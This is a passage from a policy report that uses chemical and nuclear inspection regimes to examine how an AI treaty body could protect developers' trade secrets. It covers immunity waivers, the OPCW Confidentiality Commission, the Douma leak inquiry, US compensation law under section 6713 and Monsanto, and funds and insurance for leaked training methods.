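| Serving employee | Discipline under the staff rules; waive immunity in a serious case | Start legal proceedings after a waiver |
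| Former employee | Written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, loss of financial entitlements; waive immunity in a serious case | Start legal proceedings after a waiver |
| Person or company in a member state | Ask that state for help | Take appropriate legal action |
| Member state | Raise the matter with the Executive Council | The responsible state explains how it handled the information and takes legal action itself |
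| Person in a state outside the treaty | Seek permission to approach that state | No obligation |

Employment penalties such as a ban on returning would hardly deter an analyst who is already leaving for a lucrative job at a rival developer. Prosecution is the serious threat, but the Director-General may consider waiving immunity only if the breach is serious, has caused damage and is clearly the responsibility of an individual. Even then, the Director-General does not have to waive it, and the employee may be able to appeal.

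The damage condition works poorly for training secrets, because a leaked method can help a competitor without measurably harming its owner. Under Part IX, a competitive advantage is a reason to investigate and a sign of how serious a breach is, but it cannot substitute for damage when the Director-General considers a waiver. An AI agreement should allow a waiver on the grounds of either damage or competitive advantage.

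A prosecutor could argue that no waiver of immunity is needed, because immunity normally covers only official acts and selling secrets is not one. But the organisation might disagree, and an embarrassed secretariat might prefer to avoid a public trial.

After a waiver, a national court still needs jurisdiction and a suitable law. Part IX leaves each state to decide whether its own law applies. Suppose a French analyst at a secretariat in Switzerland sold an American developer's code to a company in Singapore. All four countries would have some reason to prosecute, but each could leave the case to the others. The agreement could require the host state to act if no other state did.

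The procedure is weakest against governments. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) recalls how Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly read from a confidential laboratory report in April 2018. The OPCW had commissioned the report for its investigation of the poisoning in England of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Lavrov suggested that the poison was BZ, a chemical that Western armies had used. The OPCW replied that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratory. Lavrov's disclosure was public, but how he obtained the report is less clear. Part IX relies on the responsible state to take legal action, and Russia was unlikely to prosecute its own foreign minister.

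### The Confidentiality Commission

A member state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can turn to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. The Conference appoints the commission's 20 members, who do not represent their governments, for two-year terms, with four from each of five regions. According to the OPCW, the Conference filled only 19 seats for the term that began in May 2023. The members included a Chinese and a Russian national but no American.

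The Commission can consider a breach that involves a member state and the OPCW, a dispute that two states choose to bring, or one that the Conference refers to it. OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), which the Conference revised in 2022, set out these steps:

- The claimant describes the breach, any damage and the remedy it wants, and the other side has 30 days to reply.
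- Within 21 days of receiving the reply, the Commission's chair offers mediation by one or more of its members.
- If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts or, if both sides agree, appoint a five-member conciliation panel.
- Within 30 days of the end of the hearing, the Commission reports whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, how much damage it caused and what should happen next.

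Neither side has to follow the recommendations. Under the Policy, the Commission can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that both agree to arbitration. The 2013 procedures also refer to arbitration rules for disputes between states and international organisations. This reference may be meant to allow binding decisions against the OPCW itself, but the Policy provides no clear basis for them. Even if the United States proved that the secretariat had leaked a developer's file, the secretariat could therefore decline the recommended remedy.

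A firm cannot bring a case, but the Commission may choose to hear from a third party with a substantial interest, which could include the company whose secret leaked. The Commission can order provisional measures to protect evidence, but not to stop the information from spreading further.

The Commission appears never to have decided a real dispute. The OPCW (2016) stated in a news item that nobody had called on the Commission since its creation in 1997. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, described members preparing for a mock case and being ready to act "if called upon". The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists no decision in any dispute, but this is weaker evidence because the list has no annual reports from after 1998.

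Perhaps few serious leaks have occurred, or governments have preferred to settle them privately. Either way, a developer could not use past decisions to predict how such a commission would treat a leak of training code.

### The Douma inquiry

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian rebels then held. An OPCW fact-finding mission reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. About ten weeks later, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published an internal paper by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. He had studied two gas cylinders from the scene and thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Supporters of the Syrian government took this as proof that rebels had staged the attack.

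The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry in July 2019. Melono (2020) said in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that she had led it with the help of two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB drive. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blamed two people, whom it called Inspectors A and B. They were Henderson and Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped write an earlier report on Douma and left the OPCW in August 2018.

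The inquiry found that Henderson disobeyed his team leader by recruiting university professors to help with his study, and that he misled them into believing the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but investigators found documents on it classified as Highly Protected, the OPCW's most sensitive class. He had also shown his paper to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it. The inquiry found that Whelan kept discussing Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left.

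The report described the breaches as deliberate and serious but found insufficient evidence that either man had given the paper to the website. Both had refused to cooperate, and Henderson would not name the people he had shown the paper to. The report covers only Henderson's paper, although WikiLeaks began publishing ten more documents in November 2019.

The rules on immunity make it harder to identify the source of a leak. Unlike an organisation's investigators, police can demand phones and bank records. But under Part IX, the Director-General may consider a waiver only after establishing who was responsible, when police help would matter least. An AI agreement should provide for a limited waiver during the investigation, separate from any decision to allow a trial. The secretariat could also give each reader a slightly different copy of a document, so that investigators could trace a leaked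 copy to its reader. Neither measure would help much against an analyst who leaked a training method from memory.

### The sanctions and the inspectors' replies

The OPCW censured both men in 2020, according to Al-Bab. Whelan (2026) wrote that it also barred him for life from returning. He appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes at many international bodies. It ruled, apparently in late 2025, that the OPCW had censured him without due process, and ordered the OPCW to withdraw the decision and pay him €20,000. He had originally sought €350,000.

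The ruling matters to developers because it shows that a rushed or unfair inquiry can let a leaker escape punishment years later. Part IX lets the OPCW's Director-General punish former staff without consulting the disciplinary committee. A treaty body should give the accused a full hearing from the start, partly because firms need its decisions to stand.

The two sides still disagree about the inspectors' motives. Arias told member states that they were not whistleblowers but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". A speaker in a United Nations (2020) document, apparently Henderson, also said he was not a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the questions about Douma. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Syrian Mission to the OPCW asked for public answers to Syria's own questions about the inquiry.

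Whelan's main complaint is that the final Douma report omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. He says that he wrote to Arias about this in March 2019, and that Arias replied in June without addressing it and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. The journalist Aaron Maté has defended both inspectors since the inquiry, and in *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) he accused the OPCW of distorting its inquiry and intimidating critics.

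After the tribunal's ruling, Maté (2026) argued in *‘Highly Protected’* that the OPCW had finally admitted to burying the toxicologists' opinion. In the passage he quotes, the OPCW acknowledges that the final report left out Highly Protected information from toxicology experts, but not that it did so to hide the truth. Al-Bab, which is harshly critical of Maté and his allies, responds that the final report dealt with most of the supposedly suppressed material after further research. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter for the Douma attack. The tribunal decided only whether the OPCW had treated Whelan properly, not what had happened in Douma.

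Maté reports that the OPCW's case against Whelan included Whelan's own letters to Arias, because they contained Highly Protected information. If so, the OPCW treated a complaint to its own head as a breach of confidentiality.

Some employees of an AI secretariat would probably come to believe that it had ignored a dangerous training run. If they had nowhere safe to complain, some might go to the press and take a developer's code with them. An independent reviewer with access to every file and a duty to answer complaints would make that less likely. The reviewer could also run leak inquiries, so that the head of the organisation did not have to investigate his or her own critics.

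None of the Douma documents is known to have contained a company's trade secrets, so the affair is much better evidence of how the OPCW investigates its staff than of how well it protects industrial data.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of a far more damaging leak. In June 2025 Iranian media alleged that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. The reports cited documents that Iranian intelligence claimed to have taken from Israel. The same month, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several more scientists, and the United States then bombed three of the sites. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Some began returning in August, but not to the bombed sites.

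A related accusation was that an IAEA report had given Israel a pretext for the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, replied that the report contained nothing new.

The killings are a matter of record, but the alleged leak remains unconfirmed because nobody outside Iran is known to have authenticated the documents. Israel also had other ways to identify its targets. One of the scientists it killed in June, Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had been on a public UN sanctions list since 2007.

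Iran repeated the accusation in November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* reported that Mohammad Eslami, the current head of the atomic energy organisation, told a Russian broadcaster that Grossi had in effect become part of the enemy and was passing it information. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) also reported the charge. Eslami's quoted remark did not identify a specific document.

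Cooperation remains badly damaged, but Iran mostly gives other reasons for refusing inspections. In August 2026 it demanded a protocol for wartime inspections before it would admit anyone to the damaged sites, according to state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In September it rejected routine inspections as "irrational" while attacks continued, according to PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). On 30 November it was still refusing and wanted the American and Israeli strikes condemned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

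Iran and the IAEA did not cut off all contact. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian IAEA interactions to continue, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesperson says*, the Foreign Ministry said that exchanges would go on, while an Iranian news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards denied that inspectors would get access. Nobody has proved the alleged leak, so it would be wrong to blame the breakdown mainly on it, but the accusation gives Iran another argument for keeping inspectors out.

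An organisation can hardly disprove such a charge in public, because the evidence would include the confidential files and the names of those who had read them. The IAEA's rules also let some information reach an adversary, because the United States sits on its Board. An AI agreement could have an outside auditor examine the secretariat's access records after an accusation and announce whether anyone had copied the file. That could clear the secretariat's staff, but not the governments that had received their own copies.

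## Compensation for a firm whose secrets leak

A company cannot recover its losses from the OPCW if an OPCW employee leaks its trade secrets. Paragraph 22 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex provides that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by members of its secretariat. The company could try to sue the employee if the employee's immunity were waived, but few inspectors could afford to compensate it for a stolen training method.

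The paragraph does not make fully clear whether the exclusion covers failures by the organisation as a whole. Suppose the secretariat bought insecure servers and a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's file from them. The developer could argue that the spies, not members of the secretariat, committed the breach. The secretariat could reply that any failure to protect the file was a failure by its staff, so the exclusion still applies. An AI treaty could settle the point by making the body holding the data liable whenever it failed to meet a written security standard.

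The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality leaves compensation to national governments and does not require them to pay any. Australia's 1994 chemical weapons Act has a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc.", whereas the United States accepted liability in 1998.

### Why immunity usually blocks a lawsuit

Leaving paragraph 22 out of an AI treaty would not help developers much, because international organisations normally have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. The leading European case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Waite and Kennedy, two British programmers, had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Germany, under contracts with outside companies. When that work ended in 1990, they sued the agency in a German labour court, arguing that German law had made them its employees.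 The agency claimed immunity, and the courts refused to hear the case.

The programmers complained that Germany had denied them access to a court. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It accepted that immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments, and considered whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. They could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out. An earlier review body had also found no violation, but only by 17 votes to 15.

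According to *International Organisations Immunity from Jurisdiction* (2002), the dominant theory is that alternatives such as arbitration justify absolute immunity. A developer with no other remedy could use this reasoning to ask a European host state's courts to set aside an AI body's immunity, but could not count on winning. In 2009 Belgium's highest court refused to recognise the immunity of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in an employment dispute because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of victims of the Srebrenica massacre, even though they had no other way to claim against the UN.

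Unlike the OPCW's rules, the space agency's rules provide for arbitration of disputes over written contracts and allow any member state to take the agency to an international tribunal over other damage it causes. A developer that submits a file because the law requires it would normally have no contract with the secretariat, but under rules like these its government could still bring a claim and obtain a binding award.

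International organisations have had less protection from lawsuits in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. Local people sued the corporation, which is part of the World Bank Group, alleging that a power plant it had financed in India had polluted the surrounding air, land and water. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations* (2019), the corporation claimed complete immunity under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. That Act gives designated organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which was almost absolute in 1945. The Court held that they have only the immunity foreign governments have today, which does not cover some commercial activities.

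This change would rarely help an AI developer, because inspecting a training run under a treaty is a governmental task, not a commercial one. Another exception covers some wrongful damage to property in the United States, but federal courts have generally required the whole wrong to occur there, so it might not cover an inspector who copied code at a data centre in Texas and sold it in Geneva. The Indian plaintiffs lost in 2021, when an appeals court found that their case was essentially about conduct in India. An organisation's charter can also grant wider immunity than the 1945 Act, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Immunity of International Organizations* points out, and negotiators would probably write such a clause into an AI treaty.

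### Suing the US government instead

Section 6713 of the U.S. Code's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999) lets American chemical companies sue the US government, rather than the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for what OPCW staff do. The government pays compensation with taxpayers' money, then tries to recover it from those responsible.

The firm's main claim is for a "taking" under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. An inspector who sells a company's secrets is not acting for the US government and has no public purpose, so an ordinary takings claim would fail. Section 6713 avoids this problem by treating anything done under the Convention, or "under the color of" it, as an act of the United States for a public purpose. "Under the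 color of" covers people who abuse an official position.

The company must notify the State Department at least a year before filing its claim. During that year, the department must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. The waiting period does not count towards the time limit for suing. The case then goes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

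The company must first establish a prima facie case that acts or omissions of OPCW staff led to the unauthorised disclosure or taking of its information. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim. The court must consider five factors, among others:

- the value of the information;
- its availability;
- how far it rests on patents, trade secrets or other protected intellectual property;
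- its significance;
- whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

The company can also sue in a federal district court for a tort, a civil wrong such as misappropriating a trade secret. It does not have to wait a year, but the law does not ease its burden of proof. In either kind of case, the government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally prevents people from suing a state without its consent.

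For AI, the most serious gap in Section 6713 is that it covers the conduct of OPCW and US staff but not of other governments. If a Chinese ministry lawfully received an American developer's declaration and passed it to a Chinese company, no OPCW or US employee would have done anything wrong. Congress would need to extend the remedy to misuse by any government that receives the data.

The statute may also fail to compensate firms for leaks by former employees. Its visa bans expressly apply to people who used to work for the OPCW, but its compensation provisions mention only officers and employees. If an analyst memorised a method at the secretariat and disclosed it after leaving, the government could argue that Congress deliberately excluded such cases. An AI statute should cover leaks by both current and former employees.

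### Recovering the money

Once a court holds the United States liable, the government must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the OPCW employee responsible for the leak and on any foreign company that knowingly helped. They lose access to American arms, controlled technology and bank loans, and the President must block their property in the United States. The State Department must also deny visas to employees who wilfully leaked secrets, people who trade in stolen business information, and the spouses and minor children of both groups.

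A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces sanctions for at least five years. The President can impose these sanctions based on persuasive information, but can waive them to protect national security. Any sanction may end early if the offender fully repays the United States.

Some of these penalties would add little against China, because the United States already bans arms sales to it and restricts exports of advanced technology. A ban on landing rights for state-owned airlines would hurt more. But a President who had negotiated an AI agreement with China would have a strong reason to waive the sanctions, since imposing them might end the agreement.

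The statute also lets an American company sue the foreign company that acquired or used its secrets. Motorola won such a case against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. In 2008 engineers left Motorola's office in Malaysia for Hytera, taking thousands of technical documents. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017, and a jury awarded it $764.6 million in 2020. Judges later reduced the award, and an appeals court upheld most of what remained in 2024. Motorola had evidence of the downloads and of copied source code, which a developer might lack if its secrets leaked from an organisation with inviolable archives. A rival with no American business or assets could also ignore the judgment.

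### The Senate's threat to withhold money

The U.S. Senate (1997) had already attached its own conditions when it approved the Convention. The President must notify Congress within 30 days of finding persuasive information that an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused it a financial loss. If the OPCW's Director-General has not waived the employee's immunity within another 270 days, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution to the regular budget. The same penalty applies if a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW and the Confidentiality Commission has not taken up the case by the same deadline.

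Payments resume when the President certifies that the required step has happened, or that the matter has been resolved to the company's satisfaction. The second option gives the injured company some bargaining power, which it lacks under the OPCW's own rules. The OPCW could end the dispute by helping to arrange a settlement, even though it has no legal duty to pay.

The United States pays about 22 per cent of the OPCW's regular budget, so if it withheld half its contribution each year, the organisation would lose about 11 per cent of that budget. Under the Convention, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two full years of contributions, unless the Conference excuses it. At that rate, the United States would reach the limit in about four years. An AI secretariat that lost a large part of its income might cut spending on security, which would put every other developer's files at greater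 risk.

The Senate also required, as a condition, an independent oversight office that checks every year whether the OPCW stores confidential information securely. This would be worth copying for AI because it applies before a leak has harmed any developer.

### Whether anyone has claimed

Congress also asked for evidence of how often companies lose secrets. *Annual report on inspections* (1998), section 6728 in the U.S. Code, requires each report to the responsible committees to identify anyone who claims to have lost trade secrets, describe the circumstances, and explain the government's response. Each report must also describe possible industrial espionage and misconduct by inspectors.

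It is unclear whether any company has ever appeared in these reports. No court appears to have published a judgment awarding compensation under section 6713, but companies may still have complained. A company might have settled during the notice year or decided that a lawsuit would draw attention to its secret. The remedy is therefore largely untested, and a developer could not estimate its compensation from earlier awards.

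A similar report on AI should keep the names of claimants in a confidential annex. If other rivals learned that a particular developer had lost a training method, they would know what to look for.

### When a broken promise becomes a taking

The constitutional basis for such claims comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. To register them, it had to give the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, arguing that the law took its property.

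The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what it had promised when the company submitted the data, because a company can claim only for the loss of a "reasonable investment-backed expectation".

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
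|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise about this kind of data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit guarantee for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Clear notice that the agency could disclose or use much of the data | No |

For the first period, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court held that this criminal law did not guarantee confidentiality to companies. A developer should therefore insist that Congress write an explicit promise of confidentiality into any AI statute. A promise from the secretariat alone would probably not be enough, because Monsanto's claim rested on a guarantee by its own government.

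Under the ruling, if Congress promised confidentiality and a later Congress published the files, the government would have to pay for trade secrets that developers had already submitted under the promise. Congress could still change the rules for future submissions without paying. The Court did not let Monsanto stop the disclosure, because the company could seek compensation afterwards. Compensation would be a poor substitute for a developer that mainly wanted to keep its method secret.

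Monsanto also lost its claim for the third period because it had submitted data voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. A developer would argue that training a model is like selling raisins, while the government would compare it to selling pesticides, which are dangerous and have long been regulated.

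A current case could clarify how *Monsanto* applies to AI. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to disclose a high-level summary of their training data, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law. xAI asked a federal appeals court in November to reverse that refusal, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A loss for xAI would not settle whether a developer could claim compensation for leaked code, because a high-level summary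 reveals far less than a technical file.

Congress also protected chemical companies by barring the government from requiring anyone to give up a constitutional right relating to the Convention as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. AI developers would want a similar rule, because without one a department could make a developer give up its right to compensation in return for a large AI contract.

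### A claim for $200 million

Suppose Congress copies section 6713 for an AI agreement, and the American developer submits its technical file in January. The file describes a secret training method that cuts the computation needed for a given result by a fifth. Without it, the developer would spend $1 billion a year on training, so the method saves $200 million a year (these figures are invented). In October, a foreign rival releases a model that appears to use the same method.

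The developer must show that the method was a trade secret and that someone at the secretariat disclosed it or let someone take it. The statute's five factors would leave plenty to argue about:

| Factor | Developer's evidence | Government's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value | It saves $200 million a year | Competitors would soon have found it |
| Availability | Only 300 employees knew it | Published papers describe most of the steps |
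| Legal protection | Strict access rules and secrecy agreements | Six of those employees left for competitors |
| Significance | It cuts computation by a fifth | The rival's model has many other improvements |
| Emergence elsewhere | The rival used it nine months after submission | Laboratories often make the same discovery within months |

The last factor helps chemical companies more than AI developers. If a rival starts using an obscure production process soon after an inspection, it is probably not a coincidence. In AI, many well-funded teams work on the same problems and hire each other's staff, so a rival could more easily have acquired the same method without a leak. The statute also counts time from "the inspection", so Congress would have to add the submission date for files that developers send in.

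A developer can fail to prove a leak even when it knows which people to suspect. In June 2026, a California judge permanently dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A claim under section 6713 would be easier in one respect, because the developer would have to prove only the disclosure, not what the rival knew or did. The developer would still have to show that the disclosure came from the secretariat rather than from one of the six engineers who left.

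The best evidence would be the secretariat's access records, which are inviolable. If the secretariat refused to release them, the developer might never establish a prima facie case. If the developer had already done so by other means, the government would have to disprove the leak without the records. The State Department might receive the secretariat's investigation report, but the department would be helping to defend the government against the developer, so an AI statute should require it to share the relevant parts of the report with the developer's outside lawyers.

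To help trace a leak, a developer could put harmless, distinctive details in the copy it submits, such as an unusual order of settings that does not affect the results. If the same details appeared in a rival's code, that would suggest the code came from the submitted copy. Mapmakers have long used invented streets to catch copyists in the same way. The developer would have to tell the head of the secretariat about the markers in advance so that inspectors did not mistake them for false reporting.

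Valuing the method would be just as hard. Just compensation normally means the market value of what the owner lost when the taking occurred. The two sides could reach very different figures from the same facts:

- The developer says the method would have stayed secret for another year, so it was worth $200 million.
- The government says competitors would have found it in three months, so it was worth $50 million.
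- A licence might have sold for up to $80 million, because a rival that spent $400 million a year on training would save a fifth of that.
- The research that produced the method cost $30 million.

The government would add that the developer can still use the method and that only one rival has it. *Monsanto* weakens the first argument, because the Court held that a trade secret's value lies in exclusive access and that any remaining usefulness to the owner is irrelevant. The second argument is stronger, because the developer has lost only part of its advantage if other competitors still don't know the method.

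Suppose the developer has a 40 per cent chance of winning, would receive $90 million on average if it won, and would spend $6 million on lawyers either way. Its claim is then worth about $30 million, or 15 per cent of the loss it alleges. Payment might take four years, including the notice year. A large company could wait that long, but a start-up whose main asset was the method might not survive.

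### Arbitration, funds and insurance

Arbitration would let a developer bring a claim directly against the organisation. The treaty would have to give developers this right and waive immunity from enforcement so that the organisation could not ignore an award. A general promise to settle disputes is not enough. The 1946 Convention on the UN's privileges and immunities requires the UN to provide ways of settling private claims, but in 2013 the UN refused to consider claims from Haitians over an epidemic of cholera, which its peacekeepers had brought to the country. An American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016.

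Arbitrators could examine the code in private and would need less time than a court to understand it, but they would find it just as hard to establish causation and value. A small secretariat still could not pay $200 million from its own budget, so the member states would have to guarantee payment of awards against it.

The pesticide law in *Monsanto* used arbitration differently. A company that relied on a competitor's data had to offer payment, and an arbitrator set the amount if the two could not agree. This worked because the second company needed the EPA's approval. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues would give its technical body similar power, since developers would need approval for each monitored run. The body could require developers to pay for methods they had learned from the list of permitted techniques. That would compensate for authorised sharing, which section 6713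 does not cover, but it would not help when a developer hid where its method came from.

A compensation fund could pay firms without deciding who was at fault. The international funds for oil spills work this way. Companies that receive oil by sea finance them, and victims of tanker spills can claim up to a limit without proving negligence. If AI leaks led to one $200 million payment every ten years, the fund would need $20 million a year. With 20 declared training runs a year, that would be $1 million per run, or 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million run. Governments would have to guarantee the fund at first, because a leak could occur in its first year.

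Developers would object to paying for the secretariat's mistakes, so governments should provide most of the fund's money, and a government whose officials caused a leak should repay the fund. The fund would also need a rule for leaks whose source is uncertain. It might pay half of the loss when an independent panel found that the secretariat was a likely source but could not rule out others. That would be fairer than the all-or-nothing result of a lawsuit, though the fund would sometimes pay developers whose own employees had leaked the secrets.

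Liability insurance bought by the secretariat would have a similar weakness. It pays only when the insured party is legally liable, so it would be nearly useless if a clause like paragraph 22 protected the secretariat. Developers could insure their own secrets, but ordinary cyber insurance commonly excludes the lost value of trade secrets. An insurer would also want to inspect the secret method before setting a price, which would create another copy or at least let another person learn it.

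Governments could offer the insurance themselves, as the United States does for artworks that museums borrow from abroad. The owner and the government agree on a work's value before it travels. A developer could likewise declare a technical file's value when submitting it and pay a premium of, say, 1 per cent. Declaring $200 million would cost $2 million, which would discourage exaggeration. The agreed value could fall each month as the method aged, reaching zero after two years.

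| Remedy | Who pays | What the developer must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim modelled on section 6713 | US government | A leak by the secretariat or US officials, and the value of the loss | Slow, and does not cover misuse by other governments |
| Arbitration | Organisation, with a guarantee from its members | A breach of the treaty, and the value of the loss | Members may refuse to waive immunity |
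| Compensation fund | Member states and perhaps developers | A probable leak, and the value of the loss | Payment limits, and a risk of inflated claims |
| Agreed-value insurance | A government or private insurer | A leak that the policy covers | Few insurers could bear a loss shared by several developers |

One break-in at the secretariat could expose every developer's files at once. If ten developers had each insured a file for $200 million, the insurer would owe $2 billion for a single break-in. The secretariat could reduce that risk by keeping the files on separate systems and deleting them quickly, so any insurer would have reason to demand both before selling a policy.

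## What chemical and pharmaceutical firms demanded

In April 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the American chemical industry, urged the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though no American law yet guaranteed its members compensation for leaked secrets and the treaty ruled out claims against the OPCW. Four years later the United States rejected an inspection protocol for biological weapons, which American drug and biotechnology companies had resisted for years. Yet a draft of that protocol protected confidential information more strictly than the chemical treaty does. Written guarantees alone therefore cannot explain why the two industries responded differently.

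### How the chemical industry came to accept inspections

American companies made poison gas in the First World War and later lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 ban on its use. By 1978 the industry supported a ban, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress. Members of the industry's trade association, who owned more than 90 per cent of the country's chemical production capacity, no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They wanted to help write the treaty rather than accept one written by others. They also worried about their public image, which had suffered because of the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War.

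Secrecy dominated the industry's demands once negotiations were under way, although it was not among these reasons. At a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the association's president, Frederick Webber, called protecting confidential business information the industry's "top priority".

Companies had unusually good access to the negotiators. Senior executives from ten of them met US officials regularly. In 1989, representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity joined diplomats at a conference in Canberra, and an international industry group then began meeting the negotiators in Geneva. Also in 1989, France proposed a separate annex on confidentiality (Greco, 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). The association later said "we helped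 write the provisions" (quoted in *Industry strongly supports CWC*).

One of its requests was to report production in broad ranges. A study it had commissioned found that a trained engineer could combine individually harmless figures with other information to work out a company's methods. According to the study, many companies already used law firms and consultants to obtain competitors' compliance reports without revealing who wanted them.

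The early drafts focused on factories, mostly in Western countries, that handled certain listed chemicals. In June 1991 the industry proposed adding random inspections of any plant that could make chemical weapons, so that foreign competitors would share the burden. The US government first favoured the idea, then narrowed it to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites. European companies were more cautious, according to Greco. Their federation wanted the random inspections to check only for the most dangerous chemicals, partly to protect business secrets.

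| What companies wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| Secrecy rules in the treaty | A binding annex |
| Agreements for individual plants, fixing in advance what inspectors may see | Required for the most dangerous chemicals, normally required for the next group, optional for the third |
| Production figures in ranges | Allowed for some widely produced chemicals |
| Random inspections of all capable plants | Partly granted |
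| Analysis of samples at the plant, only for controlled chemicals | The plant may request it |
| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | US law, October 1998 |
| Compensation for leaks | US law, October 1998; nothing in the treaty |

The last two arrived 18 months after the association's endorsement. A Commerce Department official told the 1997 hearing that a draft law would protect companies' information, but Congress had not yet passed it. Compensation had received little attention in the international talks. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (June 1995) recorded that nobody had made further proposals on it. Some American firms had wanted a right to sue, but the industry did not make its support depend on one. It seems to have cared more about limiting what inspectors could learn than about compensation after a leak.

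### The engineer who played the spy

Governments tested the proposed inspections at real sites before they finished the treaty. EER Systems, a contractor, analysed more than 40 of these trials for the US arms control agency. In one, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant worked. His task was to collect as many secrets as he could. He learned enough about the process from the equipment and the plant's records to save a competitor considerable time and money.

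The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer spent two and a half days on spying alone and had less supervision than the rest of the team. The supervision matters, but the time was plausible, since the treaty allows inspectors 24 hours at plants that make widely used chemicals and up to 96 hours at plants that handle more dangerous ones.

Other trials showed how a company could limit what an inspection disclosed. At an earlier American trial, the host kept sensitive documents in a locked container at the plant for the inspectors' next visit. The inspectors left with some calculations and sketches but no plant drawings or operating procedures. Britain ran four trials at military sites and concluded that restricted access could work even where the armed forces stored nuclear weapons.

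The Luling result is more worrying for AI than for chemicals, because an inspector who reads training code sees the method written out, while the engineer at Luling had to infer the process from pipes, gauges and paperwork.

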